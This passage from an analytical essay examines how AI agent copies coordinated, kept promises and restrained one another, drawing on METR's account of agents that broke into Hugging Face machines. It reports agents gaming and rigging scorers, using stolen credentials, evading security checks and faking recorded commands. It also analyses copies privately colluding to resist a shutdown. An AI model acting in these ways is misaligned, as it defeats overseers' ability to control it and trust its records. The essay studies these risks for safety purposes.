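The nearest thing to an audience cost on the board came from experiments that could make an agent fail its own task. In one project, agents wanted to know whether crashing the program they were supposed to break into would make an easier version load instead. An agent that tried this would almost certainly fail its task if the idea didn't work. The organiser appointed recruiters to find agents with little computing budget left and persuade them to volunteer.

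An agent called KAM1196A promised to run such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent objected that KAM1196A had already seen its flag, so it had no score left to lose, and that the result would save hundreds of others. It asked KAM1196A to "please honor commit". KAM1196A was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but it reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go" and decided to keep its promise.

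This exchange has a public commitment, an attempted retreat and an audience member who objected, but no penalty. The other agent appealed to the benefit for the group and to the promise itself, and did not threaten to cut KAM1196A off. It is also uncertain whether KAM1196A ran the experiment, because the AI that analysed this exchange for METR did not clearly confirm it.

Other agents also gave in to persuasion. One had a very large budget left and worried that ending its run early would "forfeit" its chance of success. Others told it to sacrifice itself at once, and it agreed, reasoning that its chance was probably close to zero. Another volunteer was allowed to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", which suggests that some coordinators wanted consent.

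The recruiters also made punishment nearly impossible by choosing volunteers that were close to the end of their runs. Such an agent would soon be unable to read a rebuke or suffer from losing the group's help, so it resembles a leader who is about to retire.

Agents could back out. One agent was the first to propose rigging a run so that it would report on the scorer after the run had ended, and it prepared its own device to do this. Minutes before submitting its work, it decided the risk to its task was too high and removed the device. In METR's account, nobody punished the agent, though it was about to finish and would hardly have noticed a punishment.

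A few agents objected to the attack itself. One concluded that another agent was acting maliciously and stayed out altogether. Another avoided, on ethical grounds, deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but kept investigating with stolen credentials. METR describes no reprisal against either, but doesn't say whether the other agents knew of their decisions.

The group could also restrain its members. An agent that had found access to an email account asked whether it could write to a researcher to request a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed. Both were using a computer the agents had broken into, so the veto shows respect for one particular rule more than general caution.

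The agents developed other rules for shared work, including orders to hold and named owners for files. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate hesitated to replace it because only the owner was supposed to write there. The teammate announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected, and the owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead.

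Agents did get angry when others broke the rules. One found that somebody had overwritten its files despite a hold order, and in its reasoning it called the culprit reckless or malign. But it planned to restore the files and post a veto, not to punish anyone. METR's account contains no case of agents expelling a rule-breaker or later refusing to help one.

Punishment would have been difficult in any case, because for most of the period any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began signing messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 of them had published keys and signed 429 messages. The signatures let agents check who had given an order and would also let an audience check who had broken a promise, though METR doesn't report that anyone used them for that.

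The agents may have cooperated for reasons other than loyalty or fear. METR notes that they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, and an OpenAI researcher said that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that follows instructions would keep a promise when told to, regardless of whether the group could punish it.

These copies behaved only partly like Shulman's superorganism. The first agent on the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and many agents gave up their own chances for others. But KAM1196A hesitated, and the agent that removed its device put its own task first. The copies had somewhat different goals, and punishment could become worthwhile under that condition.

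METR's findings also depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading and was one of the two models under investigation. METR warns that the model made errors, often adopted the agents' point of view, and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated. The individual exchanges are better evidence that a kind of behaviour occurred than of how common it was.

### Experiments on groups of models

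In controlled experiments, groups of language models can settle on shared rules without anybody organising them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired models at random in groups of 24 or more. Each model in a pair chose a name from a list, and both gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. The groups converged on a single name, even though each model could remember only its own recent rounds.

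The resulting convention persists more through momentum than through punishment. A model that switches to another name loses points because its next partner still uses the old one, not because the partner resents the change. A copy might likewise continue with a plan because everyone else has acted expecting it to.

Two other results matter more for AI safety. Some groups developed a strong preference for one name although the models showed no such preference individually, so a developer who tests copies one at a time could miss how they would behave together. A minority that always used a different name could also convert the whole group once it was large enough, though the size needed varied widely between models. A few copies that never conform might therefore be able to change what the rest treat as normal. These results may not carry over to decisions about fighting, because a model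 risks nothing by choosing a name but could lose everything in a fight.

Models also tend to conform to majorities. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) gave models reasoning problems along with answers that appeared to come from other agents. How much the models conformed depended on the size of the majority and the length of their earlier interaction.

Conformity could work for or against fighting. It would discourage a copy from leaving an attack that most of the others were continuing, but if most had stopped, it would encourage the last few to stop too. An audience cost pushes only towards keeping the commitment. In both experiments, the pressure came from what the other models were doing, and neither tested whether a group would penalise a member for breaking a promise.

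### Promises that humans can't see

If copies did punish each other, their developers might not know. In the earlier example of a defender and a challenger, a hidden penalty like this doubled the risk of war.

Suppose a company wants to shut down a group of copies. It gains 20 if they accept and loses 50 if they resist, so it should go ahead if it thinks the chance of resistance is below about 29%. Experience suggests that one group in ten resists, which gives a shutdown an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13. But the copies have privately promised to stand together and will punish any that gives in. This raises the true chance of resistance to 50% and lowers the expected value to 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 50 = −15. The company would isolate the copies first or choose another course if it knew about the promise. Without that knowledge, it goes ahead with a shutdown that is five times as likely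 to meet resistance as it expects.

The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can make promises to each other for days without the people in charge understanding what is happening. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to an earlier message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity from the new board on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

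The agents' promises escaped human attention largely by accident. The agents often reasoned about deceiving the scorer and avoiding automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. They posted their messages in a place that OpenAI controlled, and investigators later traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them. A developer who monitored such a channel could learn of a commitment in time to act on it, which is harder when an AI makes a promise to a human conspirator. But agents had faked some of the recorded commands in about 7% of the transcripts, so a developer couldn't fully trust the records.

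Cutting the copies off from each other would prevent them from exchanging promises or punishing those who broke them, but it would also prevent them from calling off a plan together. All ten copies in the example would prefer to stop, but a copy that can't contact the others has to guess whether they will. If it expects them to continue, it continues too. A developer who discovered such a plan might do better to offer every copy leniency at once and tell each that the others had received the same offer, provided the copies believed it.
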